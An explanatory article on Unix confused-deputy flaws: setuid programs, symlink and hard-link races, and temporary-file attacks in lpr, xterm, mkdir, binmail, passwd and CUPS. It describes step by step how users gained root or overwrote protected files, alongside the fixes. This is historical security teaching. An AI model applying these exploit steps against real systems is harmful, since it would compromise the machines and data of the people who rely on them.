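# Setuid programs, symlink races and temporary-file attacks: how privileged Unix programs were tricked through file names

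## What is a confused deputy, and why does Unix produce them?

Unix is a family of operating systems, begun at Bell Laboratories around 1969, that let several people share one machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls who may read or change each file. Some everyday jobs require more access than the user has. Changing a password, for example, means altering a file that holds everyone's entries, and delivering a message may mean writing in someone else's mailbox. Unix handles such jobs with programs that run with more authority than the users who start them. From the 1970s on, users found that they could make some of these programs overwrite, delete or reveal protected files by controlling the file names the programs used.

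A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. On Unix the trick often relies on a symbolic link, a small file that redirects one name to another, or on a temporary file in a directory where every user can write. The problem has become more important with coding agents, which are language models that read and write files and run commands on a developer's machine. An agent should work within the project directory, called its workspace, but it acts with the developer's authority, often on files and links that somebody else has prepared.

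### The compiler at Tymshare

The term comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. The operating system was not Unix, but it protected files in much the same way.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to (SYSX)STAT, a file name fixed in the compiler. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory where it was stored.

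SYSX also contained (SYSX)BILL, the file that held the company's billing information. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a home files license. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

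It is hard to say which piece of code was at fault. The compiler could have refused to write output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused every file name in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmer wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might have wanted output there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and refusing each of those by name would have required a new version of the compiler whenever the staff added another.

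Hardy says the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong, without being edited, when the staff added the license. To foresee the danger, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change would not have been clear. Meanwhile the system's general rules for opening files kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new clause that allowed some category of access opened holes in safe programs, and each new restriction broke working ones.

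Tymshare then added a system call (a request from a program to the kernel) that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now state whether it was opening a file under its own license or under the authority of the person who ran it. This would have saved the billing file, because the system would have refused a request to open (SYSX)BILL under the user's authority. Hardy accepts this but objects that the repair did not generalise. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, other mechanisms governed access to things that were not files, and the changes spread through the system.

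Hardy preferred to replace names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply one for the output file. A user without write access to (SYSX)BILL could not supply a capability to write to it. The compiler would therefore not need a list of forbidden names, or even the names of the files.

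Hardy adds that capability systems performed very well and were usually smaller than comparable systems built on access lists (each file's list of who may use it). These claims are a designer's recollections, without measurements, and Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS. The analysis of the compiler does not depend on these claims.

### Why a bare name is dangerous

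The loss was possible because the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the user who ran it, and because the user could supply the name of a file without having permission to open it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system without recording whose authority should justify the request, and the system allowed the request if either authority was sufficient.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes this arrangement more generally. It defines a deputy as a program that has to manage authorities from several sources, and ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone it recognises as entitled. Unix file permissions work this way. A program calls open(), the system call for opening a file,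 with a name but no credentials, and the call either succeeds or fails.

With keys, the compiler could have used one key for its own records and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging file. But keys alone do not guarantee safety. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every key it holds can still open the wrong file for the wrong person. Their stronger remedy is to make it impossible to refer to a resource without also conveying the authority to use it. This prevents a requester from directing the deputy to a file that the requester could not use, though a badly written program can still do damage with the capabilities it holds.

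Unix took the other course. Names and permissions are separate, and programs combine them at the moment of opening a file.

### How a program borrows its owner's authority

Each Unix account has a numeric user ID. User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator's account, also known as the superuser. Every file has an owner and a set of permission bits, which determine separately whether the owner, the members of a group and everyone else may read, write or execute the file. The kernel exempts root from nearly all permission checks. In *On the Security of UNIX* (1977), Dennis Ritchie, one of the two creators of Unix, called the very idea of a superuser a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme.

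Permission bits are too coarse for some ordinary purposes. Ritchie (1979), in *Protection of Data File Contents*, the setuid patent that Bell Laboratories filed in 1973, gives the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has used. Each user should be able to see only their own figure, but the bits can only allow or deny access to the whole file. Researchers had already proposed detailed lists of who may do what to which file. Ritchie judges that approach too complex to have been widely accepted and instead adds a single bit to each program file.

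When someone runs a program whose file has the setuid ("set user ID") bit set, the program takes on the identity of the file's owner. For example, the owner of an accounting file can supply a setuid program that anyone may run. The program can open the accounting file because it runs as the owner. It then looks up who started it and returns only that person's record.

According to Ritchie's patent, a setuid program can access all of its owner's accessible data files while it runs. The kernel doesn't enforce any narrower limit, such as "only this user's record", so the program's own code must do so. The setuid bit therefore grants much broader access than Tymshare's license, which covered one directory. If the owner is root, the program can reach practically the whole machine.

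Unix gives each process (a running program) more than one user ID. The real user ID identifies the person who started the process, while the kernel uses the effective user ID for most permission checks. The two are the same in an ordinary program, but in a setuid program the real ID is the user's and the effective ID is the program owner's. Linux uses a separate "filesystem user ID" when a process opens a file, but this normally equals the effective ID, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page.

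Modern systems also keep a saved user ID, a stored copy of an earlier effective ID. In early Unix, a process could not give up root's identity temporarily and then take it back. According to *Setuid Demystified*, by Chen, Wagner and Dean, the saved ID was one of two solutions that different branches of Unix developed. A setuid program can now switch its effective ID between its user's and its owner's, which amounts to the hat-switching call that Tymshare added. Dropping privilege in this way is one of the standard repairs. But the program has to switch at the right moments, and Chen and colleagues found that the relevant system calls were poorly designed and badly documented, and behaved differently on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD.

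Bishop (1987) notes in *How To Write a Setuid Program* that many Unix systems would be quite unusable without setuid programs. Even listing the running jobs could require one, because the list came from memory that only root could read. Bishop also counts them among the most difficult programs to write, since their purpose is to make exceptions to the system's protection scheme.

### Names, inodes and descriptors

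The Unix kernel keeps a record for each file, called an inode, which holds the owner, the permission bits and the location of the contents. A directory is only a table that pairs names with inode numbers. Ritchie and Thompson's *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* explains that the same file can appear in several directories under different names, and that all of these entries have equal status. Each additional entry is called a hard link. No entry is marked as the original, and the kernel deletes the file only after its last name is removed.

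A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path name, which the kernel normally substitutes for the link when resolving a path. The Linux manual's *symlink(7)* page describes it as a pointer to another name, whereas a hard link refers to the underlying object. A symbolic link can therefore point to a directory, a different disk or a file that does not exist yet. Creating one requires no permission on the file it points to.

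The kernel follows a path name such as /home/alice/save one name at a time. It starts at the top directory, looks up "home", then looks up "alice" in the directory it has found, and then looks up "save" in the next. Before each lookup, it checks that the process may search that directory. If it meets a symbolic link along the way, it continues from wherever the link leads, up to a limit of 40 links for a whole path. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page describes this procedure.

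Nearly every system call follows symbolic links in the directory part of a path, so anyone who can replace one of those directories with a link can redirect every name beneath it. Most calls also follow a link at the end of the path, but a few, including those that delete and rename files, operate on the link itself.

The kernel repeats this walk each time a program uses the path name. If someone has changed a directory entry or a link along the path since the last walk, /home/alice/save can lead to a different file.

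When a program opens a file, the kernel resolves the name once and returns a small number, called a file descriptor, which the program uses for all later reading and writing. Ritchie and Thompson explain that the kernel stores the file's device and inode number in a table indexed by that descriptor. The descriptor, unlike the name, therefore still leads to the file the program opened even if another user renames that file or puts a new one under the old name.

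Descriptors also carry access. Bishop warns that if a setuid program opens a sensitive file and then starts another program without closing the descriptor, the new program can read that file. Miller and colleagues therefore class Unix descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities. Unix has thus long had something close to Hardy's solution, but most programs are still told which files to use by name.

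Many of those names lie in directories that several users can change. Anyone who can write to a directory can add and remove its entries, in principle even those for other people's files. The best-known shared directory is /tmp, where programs keep temporary files. To stop users from deleting one another's files there, Unix systems set a flag called the sticky bit on the directory. According to NetBSD's *sticky(7)* manual page, only the owner of a file, the owner of the directory or the superuser may then remove or rename the file. This protects only files that already exist, so a user can still create a new file or link in /tmp under a name that another program is about to use.

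### A request that the user could not make alone

Ritchie explained the setuid bit with a game that keeps a table of high scores. Players must be able to update the scores by playing but not by editing the file, so the game is a setuid program. Suppose the game also lets players save a position to a file they choose, and a careless administrator has made root the game's owner.

Alice (user ID 1001) wants to damage Bob's notes file, which only Bob (user ID 1002) may write to. If she tries to save over it from a text editor, the kernel compares the editor's effective ID with the file's owner, finds no match and refuses. So Alice starts the game and enters /home/bob/notes as the file name for her saved position. The game calls open() with that name. Its effective ID is 0, so the kernel skips the check and the game replaces Bob's notes.

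| Process that asks to write | Real user ID | Effective user ID | Owner of the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's text editor | 1001 (Alice) | 1001 (Alice) | 1002 (Bob) | refused |
| Game that runs as root | 1001 (Alice) | 0 (root) | 1002 (Bob) | allowed |
| Game that runs as "games" | 1001 (Alice) | 50 (games) | 1002 (Bob) | refused |
| Game that runs as "games" | 1001 (Alice) | 50 (games) | 50 (score file) | allowed |

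The game's real user ID still identifies Alice as the person who started it, but the kernel does not use that ID when it checks whether the game may open the file. Ritchie and Thompson note that a setuid program can always find out who invoked it and take whatever precautions its author thinks fit, which leaves the decision to the program's author.

The lower half of the table shows the result if the administrator follows Bishop's advice and creates a special account, "games", to own the game. Bob's notes are now safe. But the game must still write to the score file, so Alice can destroy everyone's scores by telling the game to save her position there. This is almost exactly Hardy's case. The less powerful account limits the damage, but the game still uses its own permissions to write to a file that Alice names.

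Checking the text of the name does not help much either. If the game accepts only names that begin with /home/alice/, Alice can create a symbolic link at /home/alice/save that points to Bob's notes, and the version that runs as root will follow it.

### Misuse through a name, and races

Alice's attack works every time, however fast or slow she is, because the name leads to Bob's file both before and after the game starts. Speed didn't matter in the case of the Tymshare billing file either, or in one of the earliest recorded cases on Unix. Ritchie described an old version of the mail command that was setuid to root so that it could deliver messages even into directories that their owners had closed to others. It would mail a user somebody else's private file on request. Worse, a user could create a hard link to the system's password file under the name that the command used for mailboxes,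 and then send "mail" to it. The command added the message to the password file, and with the right text the sender could log in as root.

Lettieri (2023) concludes in *Notes on “On the Security of UNIX” by D. M. Ritchie* that Ritchie was probably describing an interim version that Bell Laboratories never officially released. Lettieri compared the old manuals and found that the command in the sixth edition of Unix allowed the password-file attack but not the theft of private files. The fifth edition allowed both, but used a different name for the mailbox.

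As with the compiler, correct code in a later mail program became dangerous because it was given authority it was not written to handle. In June 1983, Johnson (1983) reported a security hole in the mail command at Rice in */bin/mail*, a message to other Unix users. The command ran as root and passed messages to a helper called delivermail, which could write them to files. The helper did not check whether the user had permission to write to a file, but relied on the kernel to refuse to open it if not. This is sound in an ordinary program, but the mail command started the helper without giving up root's identity, so the kernel allowed the write. A colleague, Bill LeFebvre, found that returning to the real user ID before starting the helper fixed the problem.

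In a TOCTOU race (time of check to time of use), a program checks something and acts on it later, and an attacker changes it in between. Path names are prone to this because the kernel looks them up afresh at each use. The early Unix command for making directories ran as root, checked whether its user was entitled to create the directory, and then created it. Ritchie and Thompson present this as a sensible use of the setuid bit and mention no attack, but another process could run between the two steps.

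Writers on security often treat confused deputies and races as one problem, partly because a race is a common way to confuse a deputy. If the game's author adds a check that Alice herself may write to the chosen file, the original attack fails. Alice now has to supply a name that passes the check, then make it point to Bob's notes before the game opens it, which may take many attempts.

Races also occur in programs that have no special privilege. Bishop describes programs that write a temporary file, close it and later open it again by name. An attacker who replaces the file in the meantime can control what the program does next. The program only has to run for one user and rely on a name that another user can change.

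The difference affects which repairs can work. If a program opens a file once and uses only the descriptor from then on, nobody can switch the file afterwards. That would not have helped Tymshare, where the compiler opened (SYSX)BILL because a user had named it. A descriptor would have kept the compiler writing to that file.

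## How did a print spooler let users overwrite and delete protected files?

A printer handles one job at a time, so a shared machine uses software called a spooler to hold documents until they can be printed. On BSD, Berkeley's version of Unix, users printed with a command called lpr, which normally copied the document into a spool directory and added a control file describing the job. A background program, lpd, later sent each job to the printer.

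If users could write in the spool directory, they could bypass print accounting or remove other people's jobs. According to the *4.3BSD Line Printer Spooler Manual*, only the "daemon" user and group could write there, and lpr ran setuid to root. As root, lpr could also read any document, including private ones that the daemon account could not open. To avoid printing documents that the user had no right to read, lpr first called access(), which checks permissions against the real user ID instead of the effective one.

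The rest of the spooler had root privileges for a different reason. FreeBSD's *Access control*, an archived chapter of the same manual, explains that lpd and the commands for listing and removing jobs would not have needed root if the system had printed only to local printers. Earlier versions had run them with fewer privileges. But a remote print server accepted requests only from reserved network ports, which only root could use.

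### A link that waited for a thousand jobs

Copying a large document takes time and disk space, so lpr had an option, -s, that put a symbolic link to the document in the spool directory instead. A group that signed itself 8lgm described what could go wrong in an advisory, which van der Linden (1994) sent to NetBSD's developers in *lpr(1) security bug from comp.security.unix*.

lpr built its file names from a few fixed letters, a three-digit job number and the name of the machine. After 1,000 jobs it ran out of numbers and began to reuse the old names. It created its files with creat(), a system call that makes a new file if the name is free, but otherwise empties the existing file and opens it for writing. If the name belongs to a symbolic link, creat() follows the link. So if a link from an earlier job was still in the spool directory, lpr wrote the new document over whatever file the link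 led to.

Suppose Alice submits job 1 with -s for a document of her own. lpr checks that she may read the document, then places a link to it in the spool directory. The link contains only a path name, and Alice controls the directory that holds the document, so she can replace the document with a second link to the system's password file.

| | Job 1, with -s | Job 1,001, an ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
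| Entry under the job's file name | none at first, then a link to Alice's document | the link from job 1, which now leads to the password file |
| Owner of the entry | root, because lpr created the link | root |
| Owner of the file it leads to | Alice | root |
| Authority that lpr uses | root's, to create the link | root's, to open and overwrite the password file |

lpr then made the damage worse. After creating a spool file, it gave ownership of the file to the user who had submitted the job. It did this through the file descriptor, which is normally the safe method, but the descriptor now belonged to the password file. Alice therefore became the owner of the password file and could edit it as she liked. The advisory states that a user could overwrite or create any file on the system in this way, and so become root.

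The permissions on the spool directory offered no protection. Alice could not have created a link there herself, but lpr did it for her.

She also did not have to win a race. Using up the job numbers took time, but she could prepare the second link days in advance, because lpr reused the old name at job 1,001 and followed the link without checking where it led.

The public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-1999-1102, and GCVE (2002), a database that republishes the catalogue, repeats the figure of 1,000 jobs. INCIBE's *CVE-1999-1102* (1999), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity score of only 2.1 out of 10, or "low", which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that gave root's authority to anyone who could print.

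### Exclusive creation

The advisory's fix changed one line, replacing creat() with open() and the flags O_CREAT and O_EXCL. O_CREAT creates the file if it does not exist, and O_EXCL makes the call fail if the name is already in use. Using both flags is known as exclusive creation. A symbolic link counts as a name in use, even if it points to nothing, so the call fails and the kernel does not follow the link.

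The repaired lpr reports that it cannot create the file and abandons the job. An old link can therefore still stop someone's job from printing, but lpr no longer writes to the file the link points to.

With exclusive creation, the kernel checks that the name is free and creates the file in a single operation. A separate check would have left room for a race. Mewburn (1994), in *Re: SUMMARY Security Info (root broken)*, describes an apparent race in NetBSD's mail delivery program, which examined a name and then opened it. According to the manual for open(), however, the call would not follow a link when both flags for exclusive creation were set, so a link added after the examination would not have redirected it.

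Mewburn quoted the manual for Solaris 2.3 and was unsure whether the older SunOS 4 behaved the same way. SunOS 4.1.1 was among the systems with the lpr flaw. If a kernel followed the link first and applied O_EXCL to the target, it would still not overwrite an existing password file, but it might create a new file if the link pointed to an unused name. The advisory claimed only that its patch would work on most affected systems.

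Many sites did not have the source code, so they could not apply a patch. 8lgm suggested that they restrict lpr to a trusted group or switch to lp, the print command from AT&T's System V branch of Unix, if their vendor supplied it. In *Servere bug in lp(1)*, Larsen reported that AT&T's developers had rewritten the System V package and that lp no longer ran setuid at all. For older versions, Larsen repeated another user's suggestion of a wrapper that passed protected documents to lp as standard input. The user's own process then opens the document with the user's permissions, and lp receives an open file descriptor instead of a file name. The descriptor is close to the capability that Hardy wanted users to hand to the Tymshare compiler.

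### How long the flaw lasted

Van der Linden posted the advisory in March 1994, and its sample output shows files changed on 3 March, so 8lgm probably finished the text that week, regardless of when its members first found the flaw. The advisory's title contains an earlier date, 19 August 1991, which GCVE gives as the date the flaw became public. The advisory lists SunOS 4.1.1 and earlier, 4.3BSD, systems derived from Berkeley's Net/2 release, and Apple's A/UX 2.0.1.

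Silicon Graphics had a fix for IRIX, its version of Unix, about ten weeks after that posting. CIAC's *BSD lpr Vulnerability in SGI IRIX* (1994), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer security team, announced it on 19 May. The flaw affected IRIX 4.0.5 and 5.0 to 5.2, but only on machines with the optional BSD print software. CIAC urged sites to install the fix immediately because a script for exploiting the flaw was already circulating widely.

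In February 1995, Lawson (1995) already called the use of creat() "the famous old one" in *Re: lpr/lpd problems*. Five months later, Schubert (1995), in *(fwd) Re: suid root lpr*, forwarded a message with the same script. The original sender warned that SunOS, Linux and BSD machines might still be vulnerable but gave no version numbers or test results, so the message is weak evidence of how many machines remained exposed.

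### Deleting a file after printing it

lpr also had an option, -r, that deleted a document after printing it. Users could delete their own documents anyway, but the spooler did it as root, so the kernel would not refuse any file. lpr had to decide for itself whether the user was entitled to the deletion.

lpr used access() to check whether the user could write to the directory containing the file, which is normally enough permission to delete it. Aleph One's *lpr(1) bug* (July 1995) explained that this check ignored the sticky bit. Everyone can write to /tmp, so lpr would let Alice delete Bob's files there, even though the kernel would have blocked her from deleting them directly.

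Zygo Blaxell, a system administrator, discovered the flaw. In a message of 8 July, which Aleph One forwarded to a Linux security list, Blaxell warned that users could print or remove any file by combining -r with -s. Blaxell had reported this to Slackware, a Linux distribution, but did not know whether anyone had acted on it.

Aleph One's patch added the missing rule that, if the directory was sticky, lpr would accept the request only if the user owned the file. Four days later, Blaxell (1995) wrote in *Re: lpr(1) bug*, on the Bugtraq security mailing list, that the patch did not fix the problem. The check was more accurate, but the spooler still looked up the file's name again later and deleted the file as root.

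With -s, lpr does not copy the document into the spool directory, so the spooler cannot delete the original until after printing it. Suppose Alice submits /tmp/alice/notes, which she owns, while a long job is ahead of hers in the queue. lpr checks the directory and the file and accepts the request. While the job waits, Alice replaces the directory /tmp/alice with a symbolic link to /home/bob. When the spooler deletes /tmp/alice/notes, the kernel follows the link and removes Bob's file, /home/bob/notes.

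Blaxell wondered whether Alice could replace just the last name in the path. That would remove only the link, not Bob's file.

Unlike the overwriting flaw, this one is a race, though a long queue makes it easy to win. Schubert tried the attack as first described on Slackware, without success. Blaxell explained in a correction on 22 July that the attack needed the -s option as well as -r. Using -r alone also allowed a race, but it was harder to exploit.

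Moving the check closer to the deletion would have shortened the race without removing it. Blaxell claimed to know a way to make one of the checking calls take about 30 seconds, but did not publish the method. Blaxell proposed that the spooler stop making these checks and delete the document with the user's own identity. The kernel would then apply its usual rules, including the sticky bit, to whatever file the name reached at that moment. If Alice redirected the name to Bob's notes, the deletion would fail because she has no right to delete them.

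Blaxell made an exception for files in the spool directory, which the user has no right to access. The spooler needs its own privileges there, so switching to the user's identity could not have fixed the overwriting flaw. Exclusive creation could not have fixed the deletion flaw, because deleting a document does not create a file.

The moderator of the Linux security list added a note to Blaxell's reply saying that a fix was in progress. Sun had already dealt with a similar problem. Lawson's February 1995 message lists a Sun patch for a flaw that let users remove "any file in /" with a different pair of lpr options.

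Blaxell had also correctly suspected that -s would let users print files they could not read. In an advisory covering its Linux 6.1 release, Red Hat reported that users could print such files because lpd opened queued files as root without checking them.

### Links and file names in CUPS

Many Linux systems now print through CUPS, the Common Unix Printing System, whose main program, cupsd, often runs as root. In June 2026 the CUPS maintainers at OpenPrinting disclosed a flaw very similar to the one in lpr. Cybersecurity Help's *Link following in cups* (2026) explains that cupsd created a temporary file when someone added or modified a printer. It named the file using a connection number that increased by one each time, and put it in a directory where members of a group could write. A group member could predict the next name and create a symbolic link with that name, and cupsd would then overwrite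 a file belonging to root.

Any user who could print could exploit lpr, whereas this attack requires an account that already has some privilege. Cybersecurity Help rates the flaw, CVE-2026-55480, as low in severity and knows of no public exploit. BSI's *CUPS* (2026), an advisory from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, lists version 2.4.20 as the fixed release.

CUPS had followed links to the wrong files before. Until version 1.4.4, members of the "lp" group could overwrite files through links in the cache directory, according to GCVE (2010). Rapid7's *Alpine Linux* (2024) describes a later case, in which cupsd followed a link named in its own configuration and made the target writable by everyone.

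A more serious flaw from April 2026, CVE-2026-34990, let an unprivileged local user overwrite files as root without using a symbolic link. CUPS can send a print job to a file instead of a printer, although its normal policy rejects such destinations. *CVE-2026-34990 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that the user could trick cupsd into revealing a reusable credential, then use it to keep a print queue with a forbidden file destination. Printing to that queue overwrote the chosen file. Coopersmith (2026), in *Multiple CVEs disclosed in CUPS*, reports that the attack worked on the standard configuration and included a race against cupsd's removal of the queue. As with the Tymshare compiler, the program used its own authority to write to a destination the user chose.

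Another flaw from the same group shows the limits of running a program under a weaker account. A CUPS component wrote notices about print jobs as the user "lp" instead of root. SUSE, a Linux distributor, explains that a remote user could put ".." in the address for these notices to make the component write outside its own directory. Because the "lp" group could write to the cache directory above that directory, the component could replace a file that root relied on. In a demonstration, the queued print jobs disappeared when cupsd restarted.

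When Coopersmith wrote on 7 April, OpenPrinting had published source code that fixed the April flaws but had not yet released a new version. *CUPS 2.4.17* includes the fixes, and *USN-8405-1* (2026) announced corrected packages for the Linux distribution Ubuntu on 8 June.

Some distributions also confine CUPS with SELinux or AppArmor, which let the kernel restrict a program to certain files even when it runs as root. Coopersmith notes that this makes the April flaws much less severe. A user may still be able to direct cupsd to the wrong file, but the kernel refuses the write unless the policy allows it.

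## How did mail and password programs act on a different file from the one they checked?

Before lpr read a document, it called access() to check whether the user was allowed to read it. Other setuid programs made the same call before they wrote to a file. The textbook example is xterm, which displays a text terminal in a window and can save a log of the session to a file the user names. It once had to run as root on Unix, so it had to stop users from adding their logs to files they could not otherwise change. UC Davis' *Lecture 24* (2026), from a course on computer security, still introduces races with xterm, although some systems no longer require it to run as root.

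### A check for Alice and an open for root

If the log file already existed, xterm called access() with the file's name. If the check succeeded, it called open() with the same name and appended the log. The kernel checks permissions for access() using the real user ID and for open() using the effective user ID, and it looks up the name separately for each call.

| Call | Whose permission the kernel checks | Which file it considers | What xterm receives |
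|---|---|---|---|
| access(name) | the real user's (Alice) | the one the name leads to now | yes or no |
| open(name) | the effective user's (root) | the one the name leads to at that later moment | a file descriptor |

Bishop (1995) points out in *Race Conditions, Files, and Security Flaws* that open() would always succeed for root. All the protection came from access(). But access() does not stop someone from pointing the file name at a different file afterward, and the kernel does not check that the open() that follows acts on the same file.

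Suppose Alice tells xterm to log to /tmp/X, a file she owns. The kernel confirms that she may write to it. Before xterm calls open(), she deletes /tmp/X and creates a hard link to the system's password file under the same name. xterm then opens the password file as root and adds text from Alice's session to it. The sticky bit on /tmp does not stop her from deleting /tmp/X, because she owns the file. A test for symbolic links would not have caught the swap, because Alice used a hard link. Bishop and Dilger use this example in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996) and report that several versions of xterm had the flaw.

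Bishop shows that reversing the two calls, so that xterm opens the file before checking it, does not fix the problem. Nobody can switch a file once a program has it open, but access() still takes a name. Alice can make that name lead to the password file while xterm opens it, and then to her own file while xterm checks it. xterm would then have the password file open, although the check had passed on Alice's file.

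### mkdir created a directory and then gave it away

The mkdir command in Version 7 Unix, released in 1979, had a similar gap. The kernel had no system call that let an ordinary user create a directory. Newsham (2004), in *Mkdir buffer overflow vulnerability in Unix Seventh Edition*, explains that mkdir ran setuid to root so that it could use mknod(), a more general call for creating file system entries. The new directory therefore belonged to root until mkdir transferred it to the user with chown(), which changes a file's owner.

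| Moment | Who acts | What happens | What the name "new" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mkdir, as root | creates "new" with mknod() | a directory that root owns |
| 2 | Alice | removes the directory and puts a hard link to the password file in its place | the password file |
| 3 | mkdir, as root | calls chown() on "new" to make Alice the owner | the password file, which Alice now owns |

According to DOVES's *Vulnerability Description* (1998), an entry in a vulnerability database kept at UC Davis, a user could take ownership of any file in this way if it was on a file system where the user could create files. This restriction exists because the attack uses a hard link, which must be on the same file system as the file it links to.

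In December 1988 the flaw set off an argument on Usenet, a discussion network many Unix administrators used. Bill Stewart of AT&T Bell Laboratories confirmed that it existed in Version 7, early releases of System V and 4.1BSD. Stewart (1988), in *mkdir() and security hole ***** ONE-LINE FIX !!*, proposed adding one line to mkdir that gave it the highest possible priority, so that Alice's process would hardly ever run between the two calls. He had not managed to break a system with this change, but he said the fix was incomplete and warned that machines with several processors might still be at risk.

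In a reply under the same title, MFHorn (1988) argued that the real problem was that mkdir relied on the name referring to the directory it had just created, which it might not. The part of MFHorn's message quoted by Litmaath (1988) in *mkdir plots* makes clear that a higher priority shortened the gap but left this assumption in place. Another participant, The Beach Bum (1988), wrote in *mkdir() and security hole* that "paths are very slippery" and that the inode was the only thing a program could really get hold of.

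By then, the newer systems 4.2BSD and System V Release 3 had properly fixed the flaw with a mkdir() system call, through which the kernel creates the directory for the user in a single operation. There is no later transfer of ownership for Alice to redirect. Bishop (1995) says in *A Taxonomy of UNIX System and Network Vulnerabilities* that Unix gained this call because of the flaw.

Bishop's taxonomy also treats the mkdir and xterm attacks as cases of one pattern, even though mkdir did not check any permission between its two steps. In each case, the program creates a directory or checks a file, an attacker replaces it with another file of the same name, and the program then acts on that name again. Bishop argues that security software looking for this general sequence, rather than the particular commands used against mkdir, would also have stopped the attack on xterm. That is plausible,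 but Bishop did not test it.

The pattern returned in 2005 in the GNU versions of mkdir, mknod and mkfifo. Launchpad's *CVE 2005-1039* describes a race in their -m option, which sets the permissions of the new directory or file. Another user could make the command change the permissions of a different file. Ghory (2005), in *GNU Core Utilities race condition file-permissions vulnerability*, rated the severity as low because the attacker needed an account on the machine and a directory with badly set permissions. The commands also did not normally run setuid to root, so an attacker could affect only files that belonged to the person running them, which was little protection if that person was the administrator.

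### binmail looked for a link and then wrote as root

Ritchie's early mail command added a message to whatever file it found under the mailbox's name. A later delivery program, /bin/mail, often called binmail, first checked the name with lstat(), which returns a file's type and permissions. If the name belonged to a symbolic link, lstat() described the link itself, and binmail refused to deliver the message. If the mailbox was a regular file or did not exist yet, binmail opened it by name and appended the message as root.

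| Moment | Who acts | What happens | What the mailbox's name leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | binmail | calls lstat() and finds an ordinary mailbox | the mailbox |
| 2 | Alice | deletes the mailbox and creates a symbolic link in its place | the password file |
| 3 | binmail, as root | opens the name and appends the message | the password file |

With a suitable message, Alice could then log in as root without a password. She could also create new files, because binmail created a mailbox if none existed. Bishop and Dilger attribute the discovery to a January 1992 advisory from 8lgm, the group that later described the flaw in lpr.

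The lstat() check stopped binmail from delivering mail to a link that was already there, such as one that someone had put in place of the mailbox the day before, but it didn't guarantee that binmail would open the same file a moment later.

Many sites responded by changing the mail directory instead of the program. They set the directory's sticky bit and gave every user a mailbox, even an empty one, so that no mailbox name was free for an attacker's link. Bishop says that this prevented the attack but left the flaw in binmail, where it could be exploited if a mailbox ever disappeared. The measure seems weaker than Bishop says, because if Alice owned her mailbox, the sticky bit did not stop her from replacing it with a link and sending herself a message.

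A version of the same problem turned up in mail.local, a delivery program that came with sendmail, the most widely used mail server of the time. mail.local also checked the mailbox with lstat(), but it then made a new one using exclusive creation (O_EXCL), which normally refuses links. Some systems derived from System V allowed exclusive creation through a symbolic link that pointed to nothing. Proofpoint's *older open source release notes* record an extra check, needed on those systems, for a link that someone might "slip in" between the two calls. *Release of sendmail 8.8.6* (Allman, 1997), the June announcement of the version with this repair, mentions obsolete versions of HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's Unix, that did not implement O_EXCL properly. Mewburn had therefore been right in 1994 not to assume that every kernel behaved as the Solaris manual described.

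### passwd read from one directory and wrote to another

Users change their passwords with a setuid program called passwd. On SunOS 4.1 and HP-UX, they could also tell it which password file to change. Under normal conditions the program worked in four steps:

1. It opened the password file, read the user's entry and closed the file.
2. It created a temporary file called ptmp in the same directory.
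3. It opened the password file again and copied it to ptmp, with the new password in place of the old one.
4. It closed both files and renamed ptmp so that it replaced the password file.

The program used the directory's name at each step and was written as if that name always referred to the same directory. Alice could give it the name of a symbolic link to a directory, then change where the link pointed between steps.

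Alice's target was .rhosts in Bob's home directory, a file where a user could list people allowed to log in to the account from another machine without a password. She prepared her own .rhosts file, which gave her access and contained enough of the real password file for passwd to accept it. She then ran passwd and gave it this file, through the link, as the password file to change.

| Step of passwd | Where Alice's link leads | Result |
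|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the user's entry | Alice's directory | passwd finds an entry for Alice |
| 2. Create ptmp | Bob's home directory | ptmp appears among Bob's files |
| 3. Copy the password file to ptmp | Alice's directory | Alice's text goes into the file in Bob's directory |
| 4. Rename ptmp to .rhosts | Bob's home directory | Alice's text becomes Bob's .rhosts file |

Alice could now log in as Bob. She could not write in Bob's home directory herself, but passwd could because it ran as root.

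This attack required three well-timed switches, compared with one for xterm. It also relied on the fact that an open descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if the path changes, which usually protects a program. By the third step, passwd already had ptmp open, so its output kept going to Bob's directory after Alice pointed the link back to her own.

passwd never asked whether Alice was allowed to change the file she had named. It did have to find her entry there, and this worked as an accidental check, since Bob's real .rhosts file would not have contained one. The race let Alice satisfy that requirement in one directory and collect the result in another.

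A gap between two steps in passwd could also cause trouble without any attacker. Bishop's taxonomy describes older versions of Unix that could not replace a file in one operation, so passwd first deleted the old password file and then gave the new one its name. If the machine crashed in between, it had no password file and nobody could log in. Staff had to build a temporary one by hand, with a single entry for root, before they could restore the rest. Unix later gained a system call that replaces a file in one step.

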